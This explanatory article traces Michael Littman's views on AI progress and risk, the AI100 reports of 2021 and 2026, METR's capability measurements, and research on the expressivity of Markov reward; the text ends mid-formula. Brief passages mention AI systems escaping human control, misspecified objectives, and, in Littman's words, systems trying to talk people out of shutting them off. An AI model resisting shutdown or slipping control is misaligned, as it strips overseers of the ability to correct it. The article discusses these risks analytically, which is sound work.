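# Michael Littman on AI progress, AI risk and the AI100 report of 2021

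## Reinforcement learning and Littman's early case against runaway AI, 2015 to 2020

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by acting and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. He chaired the 2021 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that issues a report every five years. From 2022 he led the US National Science Foundation's division for AI research, and in 2025 he became Brown's first associate provost for AI. He has argued publicly about where AI is heading since at least 2015. Up to 2020 he mostly said that people who feared runaway machines had misjudged both the technology and how far it still had to go.

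### Learning from the end of the game

Littman took up reinforcement learning before he knew what it was called. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Littman* (2020), he recalled that as a college student in the 1980s he spent most of his vacations at a TRS-80 home computer, trying to get a program written in BASIC to improve at noughts and crosses. The puzzle that stayed with him, which he described again to Ella Scallan for *From teaching machines to teaching people* (2026), was how a player can work out from the result at the end of a game what it should have done at the beginning.

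Noughts and crosses is simple enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. A state is the position on the board when the learner has to move. An action is a mark in one of the empty squares. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is a number that follows an action, say 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. The learner tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Here it can't get a reward above 0 until the last move, though the opening may have decided the game.

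One way round this is to learn a forecast. The program keeps a value V(s) for each state s, its estimate of the reward still to come. After each turn it nudges that estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the value of the next state s′ that it faces:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose every value starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the learner wins the same game three times, facing positions A, B and C in turn and making the winning move from C. After the first win only C changes, to 0.5, because only C led straight to a reward. In the second game B rises to 0.25, half of C's 0.5. In the third game A rises to 0.125, half of B's 0.25. The opening position now has a positive value, so a policy that prefers moves leading to high-value states will follow this line from the first move.

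This is called temporal-difference learning. Littman learned of it in 1988 at Bellcore, a telephone research laboratory, when his colleague David Ackley told him that his hobby already had a name and gave him a paper by Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. Sutton then came to give a talk and spoke about Q-learning, a method that assigns values to pairs of states and actions. It can learn the best policy while following a different one, such as choosing moves at random, which Littman called a revelation.

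### The 2015 article

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of them. People who worry about runaway AI fear that superintelligence could quickly follow AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and improve its own design, and each more capable version could then design the next. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion.

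Littman expected human-level AI but not an intelligence explosion. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. The interview is undated, but it lists a Rutgers University homepage for him, so it probably predates the 2015 article. He put the chance that such a system would then rewrite itself into a massive superintelligence within days or a few years at "epsilon (essentially zero)". When asked about a system with a fast internet connection and up to five years to work, he went as high as 1%. He argued that intelligence involves trying things in the world to see what works, which introspection cannot speed up. One reader replied that he was imagining too human a machine, and that an AI would only have to be good at physics and engineering to be dangerous.

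He set out the longer version in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, which the news site Live Science published on 28 January 2015. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that worries about powerful AI escaping human control. Many of Littman's colleagues had signed the letter, and the press had treated it as a warning of doom. Littman wrote that a world in which machines enslave or destroy their makers is "purely science fiction". He took the scenario from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: human engineers steadily improve computers, human-level programs then improve themselves in a runaway, and a single superintelligence outcompetes humanity. Littman agreed that the steady improvement was under way and treated the ending as a philosophical exercise. He objected to the runaway, which he said "demonstrably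 violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

Littman began with Moore's law, the exponential growth in the speed of computers since the 1950s, which he thought had given rise to the idea of an intelligence explosion. If that growth continued for a few more decades, computers would have the processing power of the whole human race. But he argued that the cost of producing the machines also rises exponentially, that quantum limits bound how quickly a transistor can work, and that the alternatives to silicon were highly speculative.

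That is a fair argument against endless growth in hardware. It is much weaker against the story he had just summarised, in which programs improve programs, because better software gets more out of the same chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. The estimate is uncertain, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the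 evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is also far from an explosion, but a mild form of the mechanism that Littman said contradicted computer science seems to be operating.

His other argument came from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three terms. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 variables and about a billion billion for 60. Faster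 methods exist, but the time they take still grows exponentially, and most researchers believe that no method avoids this. Littman wrote that most of the computational problems people associate with human intelligence are NP-complete, and so "have resisted any attempt at scalable solution".

His lead example, factoring large numbers, was a poor one. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and most specialists doubt that it is. The mistake hardly matters, because he could have used many planning and scheduling problems instead.

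The main problem with Littman's argument is that NP-completeness concerns exact answers to every instance, including the worst. A machine could outperform people without exact answers if its approximations were better than theirs. Littman himself wrote that people do not solve NP-complete problems either; "by and large, we cheat", using cartoonish mental models that trade accuracy for speed. If so, people and machines are under the same limit, and the theory gives no reason to think human approximations are close to the best possible. His further point, that no computer can accurately simulate reality faster than reality runs, fails in the same way, because forecasters can predict the weather without simulating every molecule of air.

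Go is the clearest example. Computing perfect play on boards of arbitrary size is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, but AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the best human players a year or so after the article appeared. Littman told Fridman in 2020 that it "knocked my socks off", but also conceded that perfect play might be intractable and never achieved.

He also made a better argument from limits there. A finite game has an optimal strategy, so improvement has to stop somewhere, and experts had told him that computer chess was already levelling off. If research is like that, each gain will take more effort than the last and self-improvement will slow down. Measurement can settle this claim about rates, which is much more defensible than his 2015 claim of impossibility.

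### The 2017 interview

In July 2017 Littman talked to Jeff Kaufman, who was interviewing researchers to assess the risk from superintelligence and wanted to know why Littman saw no value in long-term safety work. Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, reports a position based less on computer science and more on judgement about the state of the field. Littman thought AGI would probably come but was far off, probably in years and certainly in the conceptual work still to do.

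Kaufman asked about "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built with the techniques of the day, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, without any new insight into how intelligence works or how to implement it. Littman did not think it was possible. Working with deep learning had lowered his opinion of it, because when he tried to replicate results, he often found that they held only when the parameters were in just the right range. He had seen similar difficulties before. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro had trained a neural network to play excellent backgammon by playing against itself, and Littman's master's students spent years trying to apply the method to other problems. They failed "over and over and over again", he told Fridman. He came to think that Tesauro was a "neural net whisperer", and that people gave the technology credit that belonged partly to the person using it.

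Littman thought AGI was still so many breakthroughs away that nobody could work productively on superintelligence risk yet. He said people in the field were making logically consistent deductions that nobody was testing against evidence, and he reasoned that if you cannot tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. He agreed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe superintelligence, was an example of this approach, though he was not trying to single it out. He was kinder about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical failures of learning systems, which he had only skimmed. He said that getting better at specifying what people want from a machine was a great research problem, and one he was working on himself. He valued this work for present-day systems but saw no bearing on AGI, because nobody knew what AGI would look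 like.

In a follow-up email, he described what he considered the root of the disagreement. Physicists can infer the structure of distant galaxies because they know what more energy or more gravity does, but he thought it was a mistake "to think of intelligence as a physical quantity" and to assume that more raw computation would yield more of whatever makes intelligence powerful.

Kaufman suspected that the crux between Littman and two researchers then at OpenAI, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, was prosaic AGI, a term he had taken from Christiano. Both researchers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Their view was supported by the fact that networks had kept improving as researchers gave them more data and computing power, and nobody had shown where that would stop. If there is a fair chance that AGI will be a scaled-up relative of present systems,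 then researchers can experiment on present systems, and Littman's complaint about untested deductions is much weaker. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay that became the best-known statement of the scaling view, Sutton argued that over seventy years, simple methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge.

Kaufman asked Littman what people should work on if engineering alone would be enough. Littman found the premise so far from his beliefs that he struggled to answer. He guessed that loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, would still not be among the most urgent problems, but he said he was not sure.

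### What he conceded by 2020

That September Littman gave a TEDxProvidence talk for a general audience, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Be Realistic About AI* (2017), about the AI already present in everyday life and the myths and concerns around it. When he spoke with Fridman in December 2020, he was still "pretty confident" about superintelligence, and not much persuaded by the idea that people might create it by accident and be killed by it. Fridman then raised the writer Sam Harris's argument that continued progress must eventually lead to superintelligence unless physics forbids it. Fridman said he found the argument hard to rebut, and Littman answered "me too". Littman more or less agreed that superintelligence must become a concern at some point, though in 2015 he had called it science fiction.

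Littman argued that people who build machines able to cope with the world will learn how to shape and control them along the way, rather than that runaway AI is impossible. He compared this to the Boeing 747, which did not assemble itself from random parts but was built by people who learned a great deal in the process. Fridman objected that twenty years, roughly the time nuclear weapons took, is sudden on the scale of human history and may be too little time to learn such control.

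Littman said that if you could turn on a deep learning network, give it enough computing power and eventually get there, "that seems really scary", because people would not be in the loop. He was calm because he did not believe this would work. So by 2020 his case against runaway AI depended almost entirely on the question Kaufman had raised, and he answered the hypothetical more firmly than he had three years before.

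One reason for Littman's disbelief was that AlphaGo's successors kept getting better at Go and at nothing else. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote amazing text, but users soon found its flaws. He thought a system that learned only from what people had written down was "fundamentally limited" and would have to argue with people and lose a few times. In response to *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that exponential growth in computing had so far kept pace with the explosive growth of possibilities in hard problems, but that this could not last because the cost of developing each generation of chips was doubling too. Asked about manipulation by algorithms, he said he would be "very freaked out" by systems trying to talk people out of shutting them off, but saw no path there from the technology of the day.

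### Were current techniques enough?

The most direct measurements come from METR, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI models on the same set. They then fit a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t lengthens:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It may have doubled every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which would multiply the horizon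 by eight in a year, compared with a little over three at the seven-month rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Littman once drew a similar graph, plotting the decline in the computation needed to solve 3-SAT. The line implied a fast method by 2050, but he said he put little stake in such predictions. The speed of METR's trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Early in 2026, METR estimated a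 horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent gains are in the harder range, so they represent more progress than the same multiples did at shorter horizons.

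So Littman badly underrated how far neural networks and reinforcement learning would go. Whether he was also wrong that they would not be enough depends partly on what counts as new. Kaufman's definition of prosaic AGI excluded learning anything new about how to implement intelligence. By that wording, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published a month before the interview, might already count as one of the missing breakthroughs, and so might training models on their own worked reasoning. But Kaufman also described prosaic AGI as a lot more engineering without anything fundamentally new, and progress since the interview makes that look more plausible. Models also now get some of the pushback that Littman found missing in GPT-3, because programs used in training check whether their code runs or their calculations are correct.

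The evidence is also weaker for this kind of feedback. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations they designed to be useful. Everyday work may be harder for them too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from METR's trend are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

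Littman's remaining case concerns this area, and in 2026 he still held that more data alone would not enable a robot to move safely around somebody's house. METR's tasks cannot settle whether he is right, because a longer time horizon on software tasks with checkable answers is compatible with either view. If AI models got steadily better at designing evaluations that METR's researchers would want to use, that would be much stronger evidence against his view than another doubling of the time horizon.

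## The AI100 report of 2021 and how its judgements have aged

Littman had recently begun chairing a panel that would report on the state of the whole field when he told Fridman in December 2020 why runaway AI did not worry him. According to AI100's account, Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, proposed a century of such reports after a 2008–09 study of AI's long-term future raised questions too large to settle in one go. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014. The first panel reported in 2016 and Littman's in September 2021. A third panel reported in November 2026, so readers can now check many of the second panel's answers against what followed.

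### How the panel worked

A standing committee, chaired in 2021 by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, runs AI100 between reports. In the preface to the second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee says it wanted more help from outside computer science after feedback on the first report, which had dealt with typical North American cities. It invited proposals for workshops, received more than 100 and funded two. "Prediction in Practice" studied AI predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and "Coding Caring" studied the use of AI in caring for people. The committee then wrote a brief on AI's influence on everyday life and recruited Littman to chair the study panel. The 17-member panel started work in the autumn of 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic.

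The panel answered 14 questions, two of which came from the workshops. The committee wrote the other 12 as standing questions that later panels could answer again because, as Horvitz had remarked, it takes at least two points to define a line. The panel also annotated the 2016 report to show what had changed since.

The committee thanked Littman for leading the panel, its discussions and the creation of the report. This role gave him some influence over all of the text, but he shared control with many others. The committee commented on everything from tone to word choice, Stone negotiated a way through "not-uncommon differences of opinion", and three writers and editors worked on the prose. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, took the lead on the question about grand challenges, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines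 biggest promises*. The report also reflects other members' interests. One of the listed challenges was a proposal by panel member Hiroaki Kitano, and the answer on general AI cites Melanie Mitchell's work on analogy. Some passages closely match things Littman had said elsewhere, but this shows only that he was willing to sign them.

Speaking for himself in Brown University's announcement (2021), Littman said he found it exciting that AI had moved in five years from the laboratory into people's lives. He said the next task was to get the benefits while keeping the risks down.

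### The most pressing dangers

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* begins with loss of control. The panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and society relies on them more, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then mentioned research on systems that depend less on explicit objectives, which are easy to misspecify. Next it named machines that spy and kill at scale as a particularly visible danger, and it discussed subtler dangers in the rest of the answer.

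The first danger the report described was techno-solutionism, the view that AI is a cure for social problems when it is only a tool. The panel objected that such solutions often create bigger problems than they solve. For example, software that streamlines social services can become so rigid that it shuts out migrants and others who don't fit its categories. People may also trust an algorithm to be less biased than a human even when it has learned from biased humans. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned to favour men from historical data.

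The panel also worried that courts and the public would mistake probabilities for facts. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 60% chance of reoffending. If the tool is accurate, four in ten defendants with that score will not reoffend, but a judge who takes the score as fact will treat all ten as future reoffenders. The panel also described how bias can be hidden in details that seem harmless. An audit of one tool for screening job applications found that the tool associated good performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

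In discussing disinformation, the panel called AI a potential "tool for fascism". It feared that faked videos and automated accounts that simulate public agreement would undermine social trust, and that arguments about what is real would become arguments about who gets to decide.

Its best-documented example was an algorithm that Optum, a health-services company, had for picking out patients who would benefit from extra care. The designers excluded race from the data but had the algorithm predict each patient's future cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. The health system spent $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on others with the same medical need, so the algorithm tended to rate Black patients as needing less help than equally sick patients.

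The Optum case is also an example of a misspecified objective, though the panel did not make the connection. The algorithm worked as designed, but its designers had chosen the wrong objective. People who worry about loss of control expect the same mistake in systems that act on their own and are much harder to correct. The present harms and the long-term risk are therefore more closely related than the layout of the answer suggests.

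### Was that the right balance?

Loss of control got about two sentences in a three-page answer, and the summary of that answer at the front of the full report omits it. In *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, the panel wrote that public understanding had become more nuanced and was starting to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears". It also warned against hype and against the idea that people cannot steer how technology shapes society. Press coverage followed the panel's emphasis. GeekWire, for example, began with everyday applications of AI and the ways people abuse them.

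There is a good case for this balance. The committee had asked about everyday life, and the question was about pressing dangers. The harms the panel described had already happened, and researchers had measured some of them. The people harmed often had no way to appeal. Nobody had comparable evidence about loss of control in 2021. The panel also took the underlying research problem seriously. In AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the panel suggested that the most inspiring challenge might be to build machines whose decisions fit "fluid and complex human values and preferences", and it argued at length that no fixed list of universal values could be programmed in.

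The case against the panel is that it said losing control matters more as systems become more capable, but didn't discuss how fast capability is growing or what would show that control is slipping. Readers need to know both if the panel was right. AI100's *SQ7. How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used* doesn't discuss systems that their operators can't correct, although governments were one of the panel's intended audiences. The panel could reasonably have put discrimination first in 2021 and still included a page on what would change its mind, which would have been useful within five years.

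### What the 2026 panel found

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the third panel, which had 12 members. One of them, Toby Walsh, had also served under Littman. Their report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its 12 main findings. The tenth is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Littman had used almost the same words in 2015 to dismiss machines that enslave or destroy their makers. According to the same finding, existing ethical concerns also need ever more attention, so the new panel kept its predecessors' concerns and added risks they had left out.

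Cybersecurity is the clearest omission. Littman's panel said AI was improving it for banks, but its answer on dangers doesn't mention AI-assisted hacking. Wooldridge's panel treated cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both because people can abuse AI for attacks and because powerful systems might themselves do real-world harm in this area. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that AI had already found serious security flaws in code.

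The 2021 panel did better on synthetic media, where it had the direction right but would probably have been surprised by the speed of change. It warned about deepfakes, though it could still point to telltale faults, such as a generated portrait with no right shoulder. By 2026 the successor panel thought people could no longer assume that a photograph or recording was trustworthy, as they had for a century.

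The 2021 report's record on military AI is more mixed. According to the 2026 panel, military AI went from a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts. That is a little unfair to the 2021 report, which included a case study of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and noted that dozens of countries had operated limited versions for decades. But Littman's panel expected AI to spread through armed forces mainly in training, logistics and surveillance, and its tone suggested that there was still time for debate. Only Belgium had passed a law on autonomous weapons by then.

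The 2021 panel wrote that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". More than 60 countries had launched national AI initiatives, but few had regulated AI specifically. The panel favoured rules focused on the riskiest uses, assessments of an algorithm's likely impact before deployment, and trials in test sites and simulations. It also wanted more international cooperation and disliked talk of a race between the US and China. Five years later, Wooldridge's panel found governance fragmented, with governments increasingly treating AI as a matter of national security and agreeing on little. It also found that the public had been given little say, although the 2021 panel had called for public participation.

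The 2021 panel's judgement that AI had not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole hardly needs changing. The 2026 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way," having found no large effects in macroeconomic data or companies' returns despite enormous investment.

### Deep learning did not run out

The panel's least successful forecast was about methods. AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) discusses Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* and the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply that every celebrated success also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. The panel thought the field swung between these positions like a pendulum. General problem-solvers dominated in the 1960s and 1970s, expert systems with hand-coded knowledge overtook them in the 1980s, and deep learning became dominant in the 2010s.

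The panel expected another swing, concluding that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end." It listed six limits on general methods: the end of Moore's law, growing model size, energy use, a shortage of data in many fields, brittleness, and a lack of real understanding of meaning. It thought the most progress over the next decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

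The panel was right to call the rate of growth in training computation unsupportable. OpenAI had found that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Over five years, that would mean about 17 doublings, or growth of more than 100,000 times. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, so at constant prices a single training run would now cost hundreds of billions, which no company could have kept up for long. But the panel also inferred that the method might be losing its lead, which doesn't follow, because scaling could still produce advances at a slower rate of growth. It did, and Wooldridge's panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021.

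Littman had made the same arguments from quantum limits and chip costs in 2015 and again to Fridman, so he probably agreed with this part of the report even if someone else drafted it.

The 2026 panel also thinks that scaling is running into limits, this time because new high-quality data is scarce and computation for the largest models is too expensive. It expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Giving models more time to reason is still a general method that uses more computation, which is what Sutton recommended. The 2021 panel's similar judgement is a reason to treat this one with some caution, though this one is narrower and the 2026 panel describes what is replacing the old approach.

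### Mathematical discovery

The answer on grand challenges starts from a list that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy drew up in 1988. The panel counted several of his challenges as fully or largely solved, among them a world-champion chess machine and a telephone that translates. Mathematical discovery was still open. According to a footnote, programs could check proofs, and some could find them by brute force, but none could come up with an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand.

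The panel also mentioned a more modest goal, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score, though they wrote their proofs in ordinary language and the challenge had asked for proofs a computer could check.

On 20 November 2026, ten days after the third AI100 report appeared, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Bernhard Riemann had put the hypothesis forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

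ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The function equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate, and if the hypothesis holds, the error grows no faster than about √x log x.

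The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

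Proving the most famous conjecture in mathematics is a mathematical discovery by any normal use of the words, and Claude did a large part of it. The problem was also far harder than anything the panel described in the footnote, since mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it for more than 160 years. A strict examiner could still say, on technicalities, that the Riemann proof alone does not complete the challenge. The footnote also required a new conjecture, and this one was Riemann's. It required a proof that people understand, and nobody can read 17 million lines, although the shorter version is a big step in that direction. The summary in the 2021 report refers to independent discoveries, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

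The panel was right to call the problem open in 2021, and it gave no date for a solution. Its view of what a solution would need has aged badly. It thought that robust generalisation would probably require integrating symbolic and probabilistic reasoning. Lean is a symbolic system, so the panel's defenders can point to a neural network and a proof checker working together. But a proof checker only accepts or rejects steps, and something else has to find them. Finding them was the part that had seemed out of reach, and a language model did the machine's share of that work. The Olympiad systems of 2025 had already found proofs without Lean.

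### Ties to the physical world

The panel's broadest judgement is in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* The panel saw progress in learning without human labels, learning many tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and carrying skills over to new tasks. It called the transformer a promising tool for more general systems. It also said that the method used to produce AlphaGo was general but the resulting player was not, much as Littman had complained to Fridman. It said AI still lacked common sense, by which it meant background knowledge of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies.

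The answer ends by saying that AI systems "perhaps will never gain common sense or general intelligence" unless they are more tightly coupled to the physical world. The summary at the front makes the bolder claim that AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities" without that coupling.

The summary's version is wrong as it stands. Claude, which has no body, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and models complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Wooldridge's panel lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that people had believed were beyond AI's reach and that it is already transforming. None of this progress came from tying the models more closely to the physical world.

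The more cautious version is harder to judge, partly because the panel did not say what would count as coupling. Today's models run programs, read the error messages and try again, so they do learn from the consequences of their actions, but inside a computer. The panel had wondered whether a system could learn good causal models "from text alone, in the absence of interaction". We can't answer that question by looking at models trained this way, because they have had plenty of interaction. They do suggest that the interaction need not be physical for most of the work people do at a desk. The panel's claim is still plausible for manual work, because a robot that drops a plate gets information it couldn't get from running programs.

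## What a reward function can and cannot express

In 2017 Littman told Kaufman that specifying what people want from a machine was a great research problem. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton had written down in 2004, offered a starting point. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who wants a machine to do something only has to find the right reward function.

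Littman gave a guest lecture on the hypothesis for an online course, and some researchers attach his name to it alongside Sutton's, but he had doubts about it. According to *Markov Decision Processes*, a student's notes on the course (Bochman, 2022), Littman said that maximising expected reward cannot capture risk-averse or varied behaviour. He also said that good people don't pursue one goal single-mindedly and may need time to work out what their goals should be.

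*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program whose input is the environment and whose output is the learned policy. A good reward function should therefore work in any environment, but the paper gives a small example where the obvious one doesn't. A robot has to reach a goal without touching anything. On one route it is certain to bump a table once. On the other it has a probability p of slipping and getting stuck against a wall forever, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching anything. The second route is always better, since the first never succeeds.

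The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for every step in contact with something. The robot discounts the future, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, here with γ = 0.8. One bump brings a penalty of r, and being stuck for ever brings a total penalty of r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. If p is 0.1, the second route has an expected penalty of only 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 makes the robot choose it. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r, and raising r only makes the second route look worse to the robot, although it is the better one. The designer could avoid this by penalising contact with the table heavily and contact with the wall not at all, but would have to know the layout in advance.

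### Alice and Bob

Four years later, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), Littman and six co-authors asked whether a designer who does know the environment, and can choose any reward values, can always find some that work. They imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns to maximise whatever reward Alice gives him.

Bob's environment has a finite number of states and actions, fixed probabilities of moving between states, a start state and a discount factor γ. His policy picks one action for each state. Alice has to use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

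A person can specify a task in three ways. The first is to name a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must then give each of them a higher value from the start state than every policy outside the set. The second is to order policies, for example as excellent, passable or to be avoided. The third is to order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a given length. An example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

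### Why no reward picks out the right pair

Their main example has two states, left and right. Bob starts on the left and switches sides at every step, whatever he does. He has two actions on each side, so there are four policies. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the others are named the same way. Alice accepts 12 and 21, the two policies that choose different actions on the two sides.

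Bob is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the right at the steps between. The value of taking action a on the left and b on the right is therefore

V(ab) = [R(left, a) + γR(right, b)] / (1 − γ²)

This is a sum of one term for each state, and neither term depends on what Bob does in the other state. Adding up the policies in pairs gives

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

because each side contains the same four terms. If 12 and 21 are both worth 10, then 11 and 22 are worth 20 between them, and at least one of them is worth 10 or more. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help. If both of them beat both of the others, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand one. Alice could reward action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and Bob would learn 12, but 21 would then be the worst policy of the four.

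The same thing happens in less artificial tasks. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a summary for DeepMind also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, and you can't tell that from its position.

A reward that depends on the previous action solves Alice's problem. Suppose Bob gets 1 whenever his action differs from his last one. Policies 12 and 21 then earn 1 at every step after the first, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 if γ is 0.9. Policies 11 and 22 earn nothing. This isn't a Markov reward on the original two states, but it becomes one if Alice redefines the states to include Bob's last action, so the limit has as much to do with how she describes the world as with reward.

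A larger memory can give an agent far more states to handle. With two possible actions, a record of the last ten can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Partly for this reason, Abel and colleagues doubted that history-based rewards were a reasonable target for learning in general. They kept the states fixed.

Their other counterexample is less worrying, because Alice is asking for a difference that nobody could observe. Action 2 in the left-hand state keeps Bob there for ever, and Alice accepts only policy 21. Bob never reaches the right-hand state under 21 or 22, so the two policies lead to the same behaviour and have the same value under any reward.

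### Checking a task and building its reward

The paper also has a more constructive result. For any finite environment and any task of the three kinds, an algorithm can decide whether a Markov reward exists, and produce one if it does. For each policy it computes ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that Bob takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

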